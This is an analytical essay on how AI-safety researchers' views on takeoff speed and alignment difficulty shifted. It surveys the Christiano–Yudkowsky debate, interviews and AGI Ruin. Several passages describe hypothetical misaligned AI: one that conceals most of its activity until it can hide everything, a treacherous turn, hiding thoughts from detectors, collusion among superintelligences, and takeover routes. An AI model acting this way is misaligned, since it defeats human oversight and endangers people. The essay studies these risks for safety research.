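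He therefore plans for problems three months to five years ahead and doesn't try to solve every problem of superintelligence in advance. If developers found they weren't prepared for what was coming, he said, they might have to slow down, pause or go to governments. His approach is almost the opposite of the complete solution in advance that Yudkowsky wanted in 2008.

Shah thought an unexpectedly large jump in capability between one model and the next was pretty unlikely, but he did not assume that an AI's motives would also change continuously. How inclined a model is to do harmful things depends on the details of its final training, where small changes can have large effects. So a developer with a good idea of the next model's capabilities may still need to test what it will try to do.

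## Did the community change its mind, and was continuity the reason?

Shah could explain how continuity supported his own optimism. It is harder to show that many other researchers also became more optimistic, and harder still to show that continuity was the reason. Most of the evidence comes from a few people who described, in 2019 and 2020, how the field seemed to have changed. They largely agreed that people were making different arguments, but some doubted that many individuals had changed their minds.

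### Accounts of a shift

Tom Adamczewski gives the most detailed account in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), which he wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In his reading of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treated misalignment as the main danger, assumed that superintelligent AI would probably arrive through a sudden jump, and concluded that an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, was likely. Adamczewski thought the conclusion depended on the jump, because Bostrom needed it to argue that one AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, that trial and error would fail, and that a treacherous turn was likely. This slightly overstates the role of the jump, since a treacherous turn doesn't require one.

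Newer arguments dropped some of these features. Christiano and Grace no longer assumed the jump, but still worried that human values would gradually lose their influence over the future to misaligned AI. Adamczewski thought they had not settled whether this would count as an existential catastrophe. Other writers worried about dangers that don't involve misalignment: people might misuse AI, it might make war between great powers more likely, or competition might erode what people value. Adamczewski thought these dangers were rarely existential in scale, and noted that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than the old one.

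Adamczewski compared arguments but did not count how many people held each one. He wrote that it was often unclear which argument actually motivated a given person in the field.

Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, was struck by the same variety at a conference in early 2019. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), he listed at least six arguments, any of which a person could believe without believing the others. In the comments, Ngo described four changes he thought had taken place over the previous decade:

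- Researchers talked less about recursive self-improvement and more about what happens as hardware scales up, and a larger share of them expected a slow takeoff.
- They considered it more important, and more tractable, to align AI built with roughly existing methods.
- They worried more about whether a trained system would actually adopt the goal its developers had in mind.
- They had criticised the idea that an AGI would pursue long-term goals without limit.

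Ngo did not claim that the change in views about takeoff had caused the other changes. The growing worry about what goals a system would learn makes alignment look harder rather than easier. He also described himself as a newcomer with a very limited view of the field's history.

Ben Garfinkel, who worked at the same institute as Adamczewski, made the strongest claim that people's views had changed. He had explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours why he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* summarises his complaint that the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny given how much effort people were investing because of them. Apart from Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays, there was very little writing on how an AI accident could be existential,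 and few sceptical experts had engaged with it fully.

After the interview came out in 2020, Garfinkel answered readers' questions in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*. He recalled a strong feeling a few years earlier, among effective altruists concerned with the distant future, that AI risk was very high and that AGI would probably arrive suddenly and soon. People had even wondered whether to encourage students to start PhDs in machine learning, since it might be too late by the time they graduated. He was "pretty confident" that average views had shifted over the previous three years. People had become less confident of a sudden jump and of very short timelines, their concerns had become more diverse, and there was "less of a doom-y vibe". He said his memory might be exaggerated and his experience unrepresentative.

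Hanson noticed a change too. In an earlier blog post, *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, he had complained that foom was still the main reason to worry about AI risk at that time, yet almost nobody was discussing how likely it was. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* in September 2019, he said he thought more people had "distanced themselves from that scenario". He was not a neutral observer, since he had been arguing against the scenario since 2008, but he had watched the debate for longer than the others.

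These accounts are less independent than they look. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski credited many of the ideas to Garfinkel and thanked Ngo and Shah for help with earlier versions.

### Did the basic picture change?

These reports may be accurate even if the underlying change was small. Christiano, like Yudkowsky, expected extremely fast progress once AI reached human level. His arguments would not rule out an intelligence explosion if a slightly superhuman AI appeared in a world with no other advanced AI. The two disagreed about what would happen before that point. Predicting a jump requires the further claim that self-improvement goes suddenly from impossible to possible, rather than from slightly useful to very useful. On this reading, researchers lost confidence in that further claim but still assumed that AI could eventually improve very fast and that a capable AI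 with the wrong goals would be dangerous.

This seems right as an account of the theory. But the period before human-level AI is when developers could practise on weaker systems, so a modest change in the theory can greatly change how hard alignment looks.

One reply to Ngo also described the shift as mainly one of emphasis. As AI succeeded at more separate tasks, it became easier to believe that developers could build all the parts of a superintelligence themselves. If taking over the world requires five mental abilities rather than five hundred, nobody needs to assume that an AI will give itself the missing ones. On this account, recursive self-improvement became less prominent because the danger no longer seemed to depend on it.

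Another commenter, involved since the early days, disputed that the founders of the field had relied so heavily on a local explosion. The founders had wanted a single project to control advanced AI partly because they thought open competition between many AIs might end badly however fast the takeoff was. People who expected a jump and also worried about competition would lose only one of their reasons for pessimism if they stopped expecting the jump.

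### New people or changed minds?

Ngo suggested that the original proponents might have changed their minds, that new people might have joined who disagreed with them, or that readers might have misunderstood the original position. He would have been surprised if any one of these explained most of the changes. The distinction matters because the average view can shift a long way without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 80 out of 100 researchers expect a jump, and then another 100 join, only 20 of whom expect one. The share who expect a jump falls from 80% to 50%.

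Max Daniel, who moved in the same circles as Garfinkel, thought something like this had happened, though his memories mostly did not match Garfinkel's. He recalled that the main views of 2020 were already recognisable when he started talking to researchers in mid-2016, and that most people he knew who had a considered view in 2017 still held roughly the same one. He believed that a younger generation with backgrounds in machine learning had joined, and that they tended to agree with Christiano more than with MIRI. He gave Shah, Gleave and Garfinkel as examples of newly prominent people.

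Shah replied that his own experience was closer to Garfinkel's and pointed out that none of these people had started in machine learning. Shah had been a PhD student in programming languages, Gleave had worked on distributed systems, and Garfinkel was in international relations. Christiano's PhD was in theoretical computer science. Shah suspected that they had all chosen machine learning because they disagreed with MIRI's approach. Daniel accepted the correction but still thought that more people with machine learning backgrounds were arriving.

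Shah's answer is convincing evidence that these researchers did not get their views from their training. But it doesn't show that any of them ever held the older view, so Daniel could still be right that the distribution of views changed mainly because new people joined.

Daniel's dates are also evidence that the shift began before the 2018 essays. In the summer of 2017 he had already heard a lot of talk, including from staff at key organisations, that something else had replaced the Bostrom and Yudkowsky model. That was at least five months before Christiano and Grace published. Their essays may have spread and clarified a view that was already common in private. Garfinkel thought Christiano's essay had been "pretty influential", and he and Daniel could both be right if insiders changed their minds first and the wider community followed.

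Who counted as part of the community may also have changed. A commenter on Adamczewski's study pointed out that some people in 2010 surely thought the main danger was bad people using AI. They may not have counted as part of the AI safety community until later. Some influential people also became more concerned. Holden Karnofsky, who led the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2016 that he had come to take AI risk more seriously, and Daniel thought this shift had major practical consequences.

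The two sides had not debated each other much. Bergal found that many of the optimists she interviewed felt they didn't understand MIRI's views well. Gleave said it bothered him not to know why other people had reached different conclusions. Daniel had shared an office for months with people whose views he thought were badly wrong, and had never discussed those views with them. This makes it less likely that the moderates had won over many pessimists in argument, though people can also change their minds by reading an essay.

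### What the surveys can show

The best way to settle this would be to ask the same safety researchers about takeoff and alignment before and after 2018. None of the surveys or interviews discussed here did that, and some measured something different.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. Four thought a "hard takeoff" was likely and one thought it unlikely. By "hard takeoff", the interviewer meant that AI becomes able to do AI research and progress then accelerates to superintelligence within months, days or hours. The standard questions did not ask about takeoff, so the other 12 may have had opinions about it that they did not mention.

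A result of four to one does not suggest that the field had settled on a gentle transition, especially since nobody from MIRI was available to take part. But these answers were about how long the transition would take, not whether it would involve jumps. David Krueger, an AI researcher, found it highly plausible that the world could go from roughly normal to superhuman AI running out of control in less than a month. Ajeya Cotra, known for her forecasts of AI progress, expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years, which is compatible with Christiano's view of continuity. Both emphasised the point at which AI can do AI research.

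The interviewer chose participants partly for diversity of opinion and partly for ease of access, so the numbers are not estimates for the whole field. Seven participants accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly disagreed with it. The interviewer had expected less opposition to the standard views.

Surveys of AI researchers in general are even less helpful here. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe, so low concern among AI researchers as a whole is weak evidence that people who study the arguments become more moderate. Unfamiliarity cannot explain why Shah, Christiano or Garfinkel moderated their views, since they knew the arguments well.

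By 2026 there was still no agreement about takeoff. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) presents gradual and rapid takeoff as two views still in contention, and treats the choice between them as one of the questions that forecasts depend on. It also notes that even very short timelines can be compatible with gradual takeoff, so the two beliefs that Garfinkel remembered fading together need not have done so.

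### Was continuity the reason?

The best direct evidence is individuals' own accounts, such as Shah's in his 2019 interview. People outside his circle have reasoned the same way. *Why They Disagree* (2025) catalogues chains of reasoning from debates about AI risk, and several lead from gradual progress to lower risk. In one, society has time to observe early signs of AGI, debate them and respond. In another, which two speakers used, people develop safety controls step by step as they build more advanced AI. These examples show that people make this inference, but not how many researchers became more moderate because of it.

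The 2019 AI Impacts interviews cannot show whether the community changed its mind, because the interviewees were chosen for their optimism. Christiano told AI Impacts that he thought the risk was lower than many people who cared about it did. Hanson had never held the older view, so he had not changed his mind.

Even for the optimists, continuity was one of several reasons. In *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, Shah summarised four of the conversations, including his own. He and the others thought jumps were relatively unlikely. They also thought the problem would be easier to solve once people knew more about it, and that AI researchers would try to fix it as the evidence grew.

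A reader drafting a summary of Adamczewski's study expected people to handle alignment failures on a gradual path, but acknowledged that there was little detailed support for this. The expectation rested mostly on a general faith in humanity's ability to deal with problems. But a slightly misaligned system might be hard to correct and still useful enough to keep running.

Machine learning gave Garfinkel reasons for optimism. In the older picture, programmers might write down a goal and a highly intelligent system would pursue it literally. In machine learning, he said, a system's goals and abilities usually develop together during training. Developers who train a cleaning robot only to minimise dust will probably notice their mistake before the robot learns to use door handles, and long before it could take over the world. He also expected many hand-written goals to be so obviously inadequate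 that developers would have to find better methods, such as learning what users want, before they could deploy anything ambitious.

This argument is still stronger if progress is smooth, since a jump during training could take the robot past the stage at which anyone would notice. But someone could find it persuasive without having read anything about takeoff speeds. Deep learning may therefore have made both beliefs more common, even if neither caused the other. If AI improves mainly as developers add data and computing power, progress looks more likely to be gradual. If the same systems learn from examples and human feedback, alignment looks more like a problem that researchers can work on by experiment. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the changes that Ngo listed.

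Garfinkel doubted that the community had simply responded to new evidence, because the timing didn't fit perfectly. He noted that machine learning had already largely overtaken older methods by the time *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Many of the arguments for continuous progress were older still, and he saw no clear reason why Christiano could not have written his essay in the mid-2000s. He suspected that people had deferred too much to one another, had failed to examine the classic arguments closely in the years after Bostrom's book, and had underestimated how uncertain and optimistic some prominent researchers already were. If so, part of the shift was people in the community learning what others already thought. Garfinkel remained confused about the overall explanation.

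### Why work on alignment early without a jump?

Hanson instead asked why people should still work on AI risk so far in advance if they no longer expected foom. He had heard few other reasons to do so. In his reading, Christiano's *What failure looks like* gave a reason why the consequences of AI might be bad, but did not show that anyone needed to act early.

He explained the connection with an example in which human-level AI is expected to take two hundred years on average. If it will come from a single breakthrough that could happen at any time, it has about a 1 in 200 chance of arriving next year. For something so dangerous, that is high enough to justify starting work now, even for someone who thinks AI is probably centuries away. But if it will come from a very large number of small advances, the total time is much more predictable, and arrival next year is far less likely.

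The AI Impacts interviewers suggested that people could use the time to build a field of AI safety. Hanson replied by imagining people in the year 1000 trying to build a field to deal with nuclear war or police invasions of privacy. He said it makes sense to build a field shortly before you need it. The comparison, like the rest of his case for waiting, depends on his view that AI was at least a century away.

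People could also lower their estimate of the probability of a sudden takeoff without changing their priorities. Another commenter on Adamczewski's study had the impression that many people motivated by the possibility of a sudden takeoff had never thought it more likely than not, but had thought it dangerous enough to prepare for. If their estimate fell from 30% to 10%, say, they might worry less but keep working on much the same things.

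Ngo was troubled that the field's conclusion had stayed the same while its reasons changed, which can be a sign of motivated reasoning. But he also credited Beth Barnes with a comparison to nuclear weapons. Before they existed, people could have given several different reasons to worry about them, and the worry was correct even though some of those reasons would look silly now.

A commenter argued that any important field would see some changes of mind, so they count against the field only if there are more than expected. Ngo denied that the expected number had any special significance. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely such changes are in a field that is wrong about the danger than in one that is right. Suppose someone gives 75% to the danger being real, and thinks changes on this scale would occur in 60% of fields that are right and 80% of those that are wrong.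 Their confidence should fall to about 69%, which justifies some caution but hardly justifies abandoning the subject. Ngo later decided that several of his arguments were aspects of a single one, that humans might lose their place as the most powerful species, so the arguments had multiplied less than he first thought.

Garfinkel still considered AI safety and governance high priorities. He thought the community must have made a serious mistake, either when it accepted the classic arguments or when it moved away from them. But so few people had been working on AI risk in 2017 that the community might have directed about the right amount of money and talent to the problem anyway.

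## Why did MIRI's researchers reject the continuous picture?

MIRI's researchers did not publish a full reply when Christiano and Grace made their case in 2018. One of them explained online that they still disagreed, but that their views had many parts and they were prioritizing other work. They did publish a short post, *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, with a statement by Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director. Soares wrote that, in his experience, people who used the word "discontinuity" to describe his position had usually misunderstood it.

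Soares thought an AI able to rewrite itself would probably improve in leaps, but he didn't consider this the main disagreement. He expected different people to build AI in different ways, with each system improving along its own curve. Some of these curves would be very steep when the system first began to work, as Google's search engine improved steeply between not working and working a little. Sometimes a new system would pass all of human knowledge "in an afternoon". His example was AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained on games against itself. DeepMind had redesigned AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, rather than just training it a little more, and the new system learned along a steeper curve.

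Suppose the best existing AI scores 100 on some measure and improves by 10% a year, while a new design starts at 1 and doubles every day. Both curves are smooth, but the new system passes the old one within a week. After two weeks it scores about 16,000, which the old one would take more than fifty years to reach.

Grace replied that she had always meant this kind of jump, in which one system does much better than the one before it. She didn't see why a leap during training would matter unless the finished system was also far ahead of its predecessors. So Soares had cleared up a misreading, but he and Grace still disagreed about how likely such a system was. Christiano answered in the 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky that if some system could take off in a day, then years before, an earlier system could have taken off in a month, and would have done so first. In the example above, somebody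 would already have run a version of the new design that doubled every month. Soares's picture requires that no such version existed, or that it was too weak for anyone to care.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Animal brains improved for hundreds of millions of years without producing any mathematics. Then, within about seven million years, one line of apes acquired language and abstract thought and built nuclear weapons and spaceships. Astral Codex Ten adds that the step from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and the step from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, yet only the second had dramatic results. If AI is similar, developers might enlarge their models many times for modest gains, then enlarge them once more and get something that can take over the world.

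The same post also converts the time scale. Seven million years is about 1.4% of the 500 million since the Cambrian period, and 1.4% of the history of AI since 1955 is about a year, which is too short for a chimpanzee-level AI to double the world economy before human-level AI arrives. Astral Codex Ten rightly calls the comparison very forced. Yudkowsky similarly argued that humans needed only 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, and he converted this into a month between an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement and one that is great at it. On the first scale, 10,000 years would be about half a day. The conversions make a short transition easier to imagine, but they don't show how long it will take.

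Christiano replied in 2018 that evolution makes steady progress only on what it selects for, and it was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or passing on culture. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at technology, but there was no particular reason for evolution to find them. Evolution quickly improved these abilities once they helped our ancestors reproduce. AI developers, however, want useful systems from the beginning, so if a simple change would make their product ten times better, they will probably make it early, while the product is still weak.

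Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that keeps improving its products but forgets to have a sales department. When it finally hires one, its sales jump from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because the company had neglected something obvious for years.

Richard Ngo questioned whether developers would pursue every simple and powerful change. A reply in the discussion of *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* said that this mattered less than it seemed. Christiano's argument depends on human engineers having a different target from evolution, not on their being better optimisers. Evolution selects each small change for its immediate effect on fitness, and better culture may bring little immediate benefit. Even engineers who searched as blindly as evolution would keep the changes that made an AI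 more useful.

Yudkowsky was not persuaded. In his first comments on Grace's list, also in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, he wrote that he could not see how the fact that evolution wasn't selecting for science explained away how quickly hominids had become good at it. In 2021 he argued that chimpanzees are nearly useless because they aren't general. To build the first nuclear plant, he said, someone has to master physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that no ancestor ever needed, and evolution could never have selected for skill in each subject separately. It selected hominids for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains turned out to be able to master these other subjects too.

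He concluded from this that some small addition to the design of a chimpanzee-like mind must open up a huge range of new subjects at once, because natural selection works by adding genes and not very many of them separate us from chimpanzees. Christiano had explained why evolution produced this addition late and by accident, but that explanation didn't make the addition any less powerful, and AI developers might also come across it.

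This seems right, but it doesn't settle how capable AI will be when it gets such an addition. Christiano expected developers to reach general learning ability early, in systems that were otherwise poor. Yudkowsky called this "very plausibly true" and conceded that progress should look somewhat different when people are deliberately aiming at generality. But he objected that a weak general system might not stay weak for years. Its developers could see an exciting result and give it a hundred times as much computing power. It would also have strengths that early humans lacked, such as fast arithmetic, access to its own code, and the ability to become superhuman at Go after a day of practice.

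The human case may also not have involved a new design. Ajeya Cotra, who joined a later round of the discussion, noticed that Yudkowsky seemed open to the idea that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in brain size. If so, she said, he should be more open to AGI arriving as existing systems are steadily made larger. Yudkowsky thought this missed his point, because the first aeroplane didn't need a new kind of steel to be the first thing that flew. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, saw no strong evidence for a fundamental innovation in the brain's design. He thought bigger brains and increasing selection for thinking, communication and culture might explain what happened. He also pointed out that AI was developing differently from humans, since AI systems had been passing human ability in one field after another for decades, with far less computing power than a brain.

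Astral Codex Ten concluded that Christiano had shown the comparison with human evolution should not carry too much weight, and complained that Yudkowsky kept using it while objecting to argument by analogy. But the comparison is hard to dismiss completely, because human evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence.

### Which curves matter

Yudkowsky agreed that someone could always find a smooth curve afterwards. He expected that even if AI ended the world, a survivor could draw a trendline through the last few years and say that nothing had departed from it. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the problem with an AI whose effective IQ, which people can measure only vaguely, triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark, and when it goes from 66 to 200, the AI transforms society. The rate of progress is the same in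 both years, but nobody knows at the time which measure to plot.

Smooth changes in ability can also produce sudden changes in behaviour. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to do nothing suspicious, since its operators would catch it, but that reason disappears once it is certain it can hide everything. Yudkowsky thought an AI might go from 95% to that certainty within hours, and that its operators would see nothing unusual.

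Christiano, however, had predicted smooth progress only on measures that many people were working hard to improve. Cotra explained that in aviation, such a measure would be something like the cost per mile of travel, rather than the height a machine can reach. The Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk in 1903 was new, but aeroplanes had little effect on travel until people had spent decades improving them. In her account of Christiano's view, AI had already had its Kitty Hawk, perhaps with AlexNet in 2012, and was now in the long period of improvement. Yudkowsky thought AI's Kitty Hawk was still to come. He called the arrival of AGI "just a Thing That Happens", meaning that it need not be the culmination of earlier progress in AI.

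Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked why the history of bridges and steamships should matter here. He argued that an undiscovered algorithm that can do science at a human level without enormous computing power either exists or doesn't, and that the length of bridges doesn't seem to depend on which is true. Shulman answered that, historically, when thousands of people contribute to a technology, progress usually comes from many modest ideas rather than one huge one, including in computer science. He expected AI to speed up its own development dramatically, but he thought a giant leap in algorithms at the same moment would be a second unlikely event, which the acceleration didn't require.

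Rohin Shah allowed that specific knowledge about a technology can outweigh the historical record. Nuclear weapons relied on new physics, so people had reason to expect a jump before anyone tested a bomb. He saw nothing comparable in AI, and suspected that Yudkowsky regarded general intelligence as different in kind from what neural networks do. The history of technology can make a hidden threshold look unlikely but can't rule one out, and Yudkowsky's chimpanzee example shows at most that one exists somewhere.

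### Poor prototypes and missed opportunities

Christiano accepted that new approaches sometimes replace old ones. But he expected a new approach to start out worse than the old one, then improve faster and overtake it, so people would usually have time to see the change coming. One critic objected that early cars were bad, so they attracted little money and hardly troubled anyone who had invested in horses, until they became good enough to replace horses. On this view, a poor first version makes a sudden change more likely, because so much room for improvement remains when investors finally put money in.

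Christiano replied that in a large field, investors notice a promising approach and spend heavily on it well before it overtakes the best existing one. How much warning this gives depends on how fast the new approach improves. If it starts at a tenth of the old one's performance, it catches up in a little over three years if it doubles every year, or a little over three weeks if it doubles every week.

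Yudkowsky doubted that investors would notice in time. The Wright brothers spent very little compared with everyone else trying to improve travel, and the builders of the first atomic pile spent little compared with the world's armed forces. He thought the decisive AI could likewise be a strange prototype at the edge of an industry worth trillions. The investor Peter Thiel calls important things that people could find out but few have "secrets". In Yudkowsky's reading, Christiano's argument held only if there were no secrets about AGI, so that everyone knew the profitable path and many firms were already on it. In a world that efficient, Yudkowsky said, mRNA vaccine factories would have been ready before Covid-19 arrived.

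Yudkowsky could imagine AGI emerging from thousands of small improvements, as better computer chips do, with dozens of competitors pursuing it, but he objected to treating this as the default. Even chipmaking had leaders who were hard to catch, and he asked how Nvidia could charge about ten times what its graphics chips cost if competition worked as Christiano described. Christiano answered that the market had been too small to attract serious rivals and that Nvidia would not be able to keep its margin. He admitted that a similar bet had failed the year before, when he mostly bought other semiconductor shares, which rose by 50% while Nvidia's rose by 70%.

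Another critic thought the theory could explain away any counterexample. If a small team overtakes a crowded industry, one can always say that the team's own corner of the industry was empty. Christiano replied with a more definite claim. He would be surprised if an obscure technology suddenly overtook the best existing one at a task people cared about a lot, even a task as broad as making money. He thought this happened sometimes but accounted for a small part of progress. He put the chance of the wilder kind of takeoff Yudkowsky imagined at 10–20%, though he later put a similar scenario below 10%. Yudkowsky often complained that Christiano had no right to be so confident that such a takeoff was unlikely.

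### Slow adoption

Yudkowsky expected regulation to hold back growth, so he thought the economy could change suddenly even if AI improved smoothly. According to Astral Codex Ten, he thought AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car, because governments would take so long to approve the cars. Even perfect machine translation would not make it legal for firms to hire freely across borders. He believed that modern economies reward cleverness only when it is large enough to get around the rules. For example, a slightly better version of e-gold, an earlier digital currency, would still have been illegal, so somebody had to invent Bitcoin.

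Christiano thought AI could improve many things in the meantime, including factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and power lines. Some countries might refuse to build such things, but he doubted that all of them would. He also thought AI could have wide economic effects without being widely adopted. Google was already about 1% of the American economy, and he imagined that Google and its peers might reach 10–20% while they spent enormous sums on automating AI research.

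Even if Yudkowsky was right about regulation, developers could still study an AI in the laboratory and learn how it fails while regulators kept it off the roads. Slow adoption is therefore a much stronger objection to Christiano's forecast about growth than to the case for learning from weaker systems. It is also a stronger objection to the hope that the public and governments would receive a clear warning, though Yudkowsky thought little of that hope anyway. He expected them to react to alarming AI as they had reacted to Covid-19, with their usual procedures and at their usual pace.

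### What each was willing to predict

Christiano repeatedly asked for a bet, arguing that if a powerful AI could appear suddenly at the end, then products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes appear suddenly before it. Yudkowsky didn't think this followed. He expected regulation to prevent most of those products, and he thought the last system would be the first to cross some threshold, such as the point at which self-improvement sustains itself.

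Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find a bet about Codex, OpenAI's new model for writing code. Christiano expected its income to rise quickly to less than $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two. His forecast was so wide that it was hard to bet against, but he would also deserve little credit if events fell within it.

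| Subject | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| World output | Very likely to grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe | Probably stays near its usual rate until a catastrophe |
| Spending on AI before the decisive system | Trillions of dollars, on closely related technology | Possibly trillions, but perhaps not on the approach that matters |
| Automation of AI research | Gradual, and well advanced before any catastrophe | Complete automation probably comes only after the catastrophe |
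| Existing benchmarks over the next few years | Mostly continue on trend | Mostly continue on trend |
| Progress once AI is far beyond humans | Extremely fast | Extremely fast |

The two rows on which they agreed covered most of what anyone could check soon. Yudkowsky trusted benchmark trends in the short run, partly because developers train their systems to do well on benchmarks. Cotra suggested betting on how many of a set of benchmarks would jump above their trends, but Yudkowsky feared that he and Christiano would extrapolate the same trend from the same data and each claim the forecast as his own. They eventually agreed on one bet, about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

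On the rows where they disagreed, Yudkowsky was willing to say that Christiano's forecast was coming true if output grew by 10% in a year because of AI. But no comparable event before the catastrophe would have shown that Yudkowsky was right. Christiano could accept a disagreement with no early test, but said that Yudkowsky should then stop claiming that events had vindicated him.

### Why neither side moved

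Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed even about past progress. Yudkowsky thought AI between 2015 and 2020 had surprised people who believed in smooth progress, and cited AlphaGo, the language model GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes. He thought reality had turned out even further from Hanson's view than his own view was. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's view had been much more wrong than right, to the extent that it predicted anything about those years. He attributed the jump in Go largely to a big laboratory entering a game that individual programmers had worked on, and expected progress to look ordinary after accounting for the extra spending.

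Jan Kulveit, who argued for continuity, suggested that researchers' expectations about jumps are deep priors that come more from a lifetime of doing mathematics and science than from particular facts about AI. One more observation hardly changes such a prior, and clever people can usually reinterpret the observation to fit. Kulveit noticed that someone who expects a jump in one respect, such as how general an AI's reasoning is, tends to expect jumps in others, such as whether alignment methods will keep working. He read Soares's 2018 statement as an expectation of discontinuities at every level.

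Reactions to DeepMind's Gato fit this description. The 2022 model could play games, caption images and control a robot arm. Some readers on the forum LessWrong called it "sub-human-level AGI", while others found it "thoroughly underwhelming". People could treat it as the weak general system Christiano had predicted, or deny that it was general in any way that mattered.

Kulveit's explanation is plausible but incomplete. He cited the years between Christiano's essay and the 2021 exchange as evidence of how little discussion achieves, but a commenter doubted that Christiano and Yudkowsky had discussed takeoff at all in between. They also spent much of the exchange working out what the other meant. Yudkowsky could not see what measure Christiano had in mind when he described AI as "roughly as fast as the humans" at research, and Christiano could not tell what Yudkowsky's view ruled out. Yudkowsky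 wrote that he was tired, had lost a lot of hope and no longer had the energy for calm arguments.

He also had less reason than Christiano to care who was right. He once imagined an AI that doubled world output over four years by persuading voters to allow open borders and more housing, which would have met Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. He still expected everyone to die afterward, once somebody developed real AGI.

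## Why might alignment stay hard even if progress is continuous?

Yudkowsky expected a jump in AI capability, but he did not think people would be safe without one. He gave his reasons in 2022 in a long numbered list, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. He set a low standard for success, which was a powerful AI that performed one decisive engineering task and had less than an even chance of killing over a billion people. He thought the problem was solvable and that researchers would find out which ideas worked if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but they could not retry after a mistake that killed everyone.

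Gradual progress is supposed to give people practice before that point, so it matters how much of the list depends on a sudden jump. In *Continuity Assumptions*, Kulveit named thirteen items where he thought discontinuity was either the whole argument or a large part of what made the problem deadly.

| Points | Yudkowsky's claim |
|---|---|
| 3 | People must align the first AI capable of killing everyone on the first attempt |
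| 5, 6, 7 | A weak, safe AI is not enough, because somebody must use AI for a task powerful enough to stop others from building a dangerous one |
| 10, 11, 12, 13 | Alignment learned in safe training must carry over to dangerous use, where new problems appear |
| 26 | Discovering that a medium-strength AI plans to kill people doesn't show anyone how to build a stronger one that doesn't |
| 30, 31 | People can't fully check a powerful AI's plans, or learn from its behaviour what it wants to hide |
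| 34, 35 | Superintelligent AIs would cooperate with one another and leave humans out |

Kulveit thought these stories were less likely if progress is continuous, but that different ones would replace them. His list is incomplete. It omits point 15, which explicitly predicts fast gains in capability. It also omits the claims that an AI's capabilities generalise further than its alignment (points 21 and 22) and that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches an AI to hide them (point 27). These two claims could be true however smoothly AI improves.

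### Three thresholds

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied to Kulveit that even the listed points could hold in a slow takeoff. He described three levels of capability that AI might pass as it improves. At level X, an AI can kill everyone unless people have worked out how to control it. At level Y, people and their AI can carry out what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, something that prevents anybody else from building an AI that destroys the world. At level Z, people can no longer understand what is going on inside the system. Byrnes read Yudkowsky as claiming that AI reaches Z first, then X, then Y.

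Continuous progress doesn't determine whether AI becomes able to destroy the world before people can use it to protect the world. Suppose capability rises by one unit a month, and AI could destroy the world at level 100 but couldn't be used to protect it until level 112. People would then face a year of danger without that protection. Slower progress would lengthen this period, although it would also give researchers more time to work on alignment. If AI could be used for protection at level 88 instead, people would have a year to protect themselves before the danger arrived.

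Yudkowsky thought X came first because stopping every other developer takes a great deal of power. His example of a large enough task was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. He didn't recommend this, and called it a mild overestimate of what was needed. Nobody had found a task that was both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to work, and he saw no reason to expect one to exist. He also guessed that five other groups would be able to destroy the world two years after the leader could.

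Kulveit wanted to drop pivotal acts altogether. No single AI can kill everyone today, and he suggested keeping this true as AI improves, much as an economy can grow without one person coming to own everything. Byrnes answered that people would then need a defence against every route to catastrophe before an out-of-control AI could use it, including engineered plagues, attacks on the power grid, attempts to trick countries into nuclear war, and probably others that nobody had thought of. Some defences may be harder to build than the attacks they are meant to stop. Laws and distrust of their own AI would also constrain the defenders. For example, Byrnes doubted that any military would give an AI full access to its nuclear weapons computers to secure them.

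Byrnes thought the world could probably survive one missing defence, with nanotechnology as the exception, but he saw many ways for two or three to be missing. Suppose people need ten defences and each has a 90% chance of being ready. If these chances are independent, there is about a 35% chance that all ten are ready and about a 74% chance that at most one is missing. They probably aren't independent, because distrust of AI or governments' failure to cooperate could delay several defences at once.

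In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a response to Yudkowsky's list, Christiano argued that the idea of a pivotal act was misleading. Aligned AIs could advance alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and take up the opportunities that an unaligned AI would have used to grow. None of this has to be decisive on its own. If he is right, how capable an AI must be to take over depends on how well the world is defended. This is a good reply to the claim about order, but some AI may eventually be strong enough to overcome even good defenses, and methods tested on weaker systems will have to work on that one.

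### What practice can teach

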